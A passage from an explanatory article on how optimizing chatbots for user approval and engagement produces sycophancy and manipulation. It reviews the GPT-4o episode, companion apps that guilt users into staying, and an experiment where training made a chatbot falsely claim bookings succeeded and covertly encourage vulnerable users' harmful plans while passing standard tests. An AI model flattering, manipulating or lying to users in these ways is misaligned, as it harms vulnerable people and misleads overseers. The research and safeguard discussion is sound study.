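| Higher rate of daily return | Implicit | Reportedly one reason the version stood out in A/B tests | Four employees, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

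OpenAI confirms that users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but gives no figures and does not mention return rates. The employees' claim includes no figures either. Neither account mentions OpenAI using return rates as a reward in training. But if the company compared several versions and released one that more people came back to, it was still selecting for that behaviour, much as Pang's software selected one of 20 messages.

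The newspaper is also more definite about the cause than OpenAI is. It reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, whereas OpenAI writes that each of several changes "may have played a part".

Before OpenAI released the new version, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, that it had no specific test for sycophancy, and that it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

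Complaints began immediately after the release, but they came from the most vocal users, so they don't show that most people disliked the update. The average user may have preferred it, at least for the few days it was available. If so, the A/B test measured users' preferences correctly, and the mistake was to assume that what people like in the short term is good for them.

The tension continued after the withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and that some users found it colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

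### Why people rate flattery highly

Experiments outside OpenAI confirm that people tend to rate flattering answers highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 800 people to a chatbot that affirmed their actions or to one that didn't. Each person spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict they'd had with someone in their lives.

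Participants rated the affirming version's answers about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. After the conversation, they rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, 804 people read a single answer to an invented conflict and judged it from the user's point of view. Quality ratings again differed by about 9%, and the effects on judgment were larger.

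Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They also report that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the requests involved deception or illegal behaviour.

The live experiment used real conflicts, but participants only stated what they intended to do, and Cheng and colleagues did not observe whether anyone apologized or came back to the chatbot. They also could not check who was right in each conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident. This is less of a problem in the experiment with invented conflicts, because the researchers chose cases in which an online community had judged the user to be wrong.

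These results help explain the GPT-4o episode. If users rate affirming answers higher and also come back for more, ratings and usage will agree. A developer who treats usage as an independent check on ratings will be reassured, even though both reflect the same liking for approval.

### Companions that delay goodbyes

A system can also keep people talking without pleasing them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell is useful evidence because it shows that the user wants to stop, whereas silence is ambiguous.

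The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a farewell and recorded the app's response, repeating this 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted that the user would miss out on something or ignored the farewell.

| App | Manipulative responses to a farewell |
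|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, and 31.2% with it. De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast as a sign that an app's purpose influences its behaviour. But they had no access to the companies' training methods, so the audit can't show that optimizing for engagement caused these responses. On apps where users create the characters, some characters may behave possessively because users wrote them that way.

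To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 participants to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 different people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The last column of the table gives these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

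| Chatbot's response to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
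| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this mainly to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In 75.4% of the conversations where the participant replied to a manipulative message, they said again that they wanted to leave. Many participants also stayed polite, as if leaving abruptly would be rude to the chatbot.

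A rule that rewards continuation would mislabel most of these conversations. One participant answered the chatbot's plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Under Pang's simplest rule, the plea counts as a good message because the participant replied to it, while a friendly goodbye that gets no reply counts as a bad one. Training on such labels would therefore encourage pleading, even if no one at the company intended it.

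The hint about "one more thing" had by far the largest effect on behaviour, but it did not make people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that monitored only threats to leave would therefore detect the arm-grabbing tactic but miss the hint.

The extra time and messages were real behaviour, but the participants were paid, and the researchers had instructed them to say goodbye. Someone who really has to catch a train may be harder to delay. The results on leaving the app are based on intentions about an imaginary product, so they can't show how many customers a real company would lose.

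### Learning which users to manipulate

Neither experiment trained a model, so neither shows that a system would discover such tactics by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from another language model playing the user.

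In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, which the user could not check, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users asked for support with a harmful plan, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

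Real users would probably not all reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users reward responsible advice and only a small minority reward encouragement. The descriptions of this minority implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

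Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of responsible advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone responsible advice gets 98 approvals, encouraging everyone gets two, and adapting the advice to each user gets all 100. Training therefore favours adapting the advice, and an A/B test against responsible advice for everyone would show a small, welcome improvement of two points in the approval rate.

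The simulation shows that a model can learn this from ratings, but not how often real users would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues note that testing it on people would be costly and possibly unethical. They used explicit ratings, but the same argument applies to implicit signals. If a few vulnerable users respond to harmful messages by talking for longer, rewarding long conversations could teach a system that can recognize those users to treat them differently.

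### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Combining signals can remove some of the worst effects. In Pang's experiment, requiring replies to be joyful as well as at least five words long increased the lead and more than halved the share of controversial messages. The combined reward in Chai's test also had the highest retention. But a combination only helps with faults that at least one of its signals detects. A flattering answer, for example, could get a long, joyful reply, no retry and a return visit the next day.

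Surveys can detect some effects that do not show up in usage data, as they did for the Twitter users who spent more time on a timeline they hardly preferred. In a further experiment with 1,160 people by De Freitas and colleagues, the hint about "one more thing" again kept participants longer. After a long conversation, it raised their curiosity from about 52 to 68 points out of 100 but barely changed how much they expected to enjoy continuing (58 without the hint and 57 with it). A company that asked about enjoyment could therefore have seen that the extra time did not mean the product was better.

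The choice of question matters, however. Cheng's participants rated flattering answers higher in quality, so training on those ratings would encourage flattery. People who read the five manipulative farewells found all of them more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, including the hint that did not make them want to leave the app. Asking about a specific fault may reveal what a general question misses, but the developer has to suspect the fault first.

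Another safeguard is to have the system evaluated by people whose judgments play no part in its training. Pang's crowdworkers found that optimizing for replies had not improved the messages. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, but the company went with its A/B test results. OpenAI has since committed to treating such behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. Its announcement gives no results yet on whether the new process works.

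Automatic tests are a weaker substitute. A test that contains no conversations with vulnerable users can't show how a chatbot treats them. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained chatbots and often found no increase in either. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful advice, the scores were the same as before training.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to divert users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

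A developer can also limit how strongly the system optimizes the signal, for example by having it choose the best of several candidate messages. If a chatbot would write a message with probability p, that message appears among 20 candidates with a probability of at most 20p. A threat that it would write once in 10,000 attempts can therefore reach users at most once in 500 messages, however highly the classifier scores it. Repeated training has no such limit, because each round can make the threat more probable.

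The increase in BlenderBot's controversial messages suggests that this protects against rare messages but not common ones. Stopping training early would have reduced the harm from Williams's chatbots but not prevented it, because harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Cursor collects new data from each version of Composer, partly because training on reactions to older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. It also tests each version before release.

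None of these results shows how much optimization is safe. Irvine and colleagues found that choosing among 16 candidate messages instead of four lengthened Chai conversations by another 13.6%. They did not report whether users were happier with those conversations, so the experiment can't show at what point a higher score stopped being an improvement.
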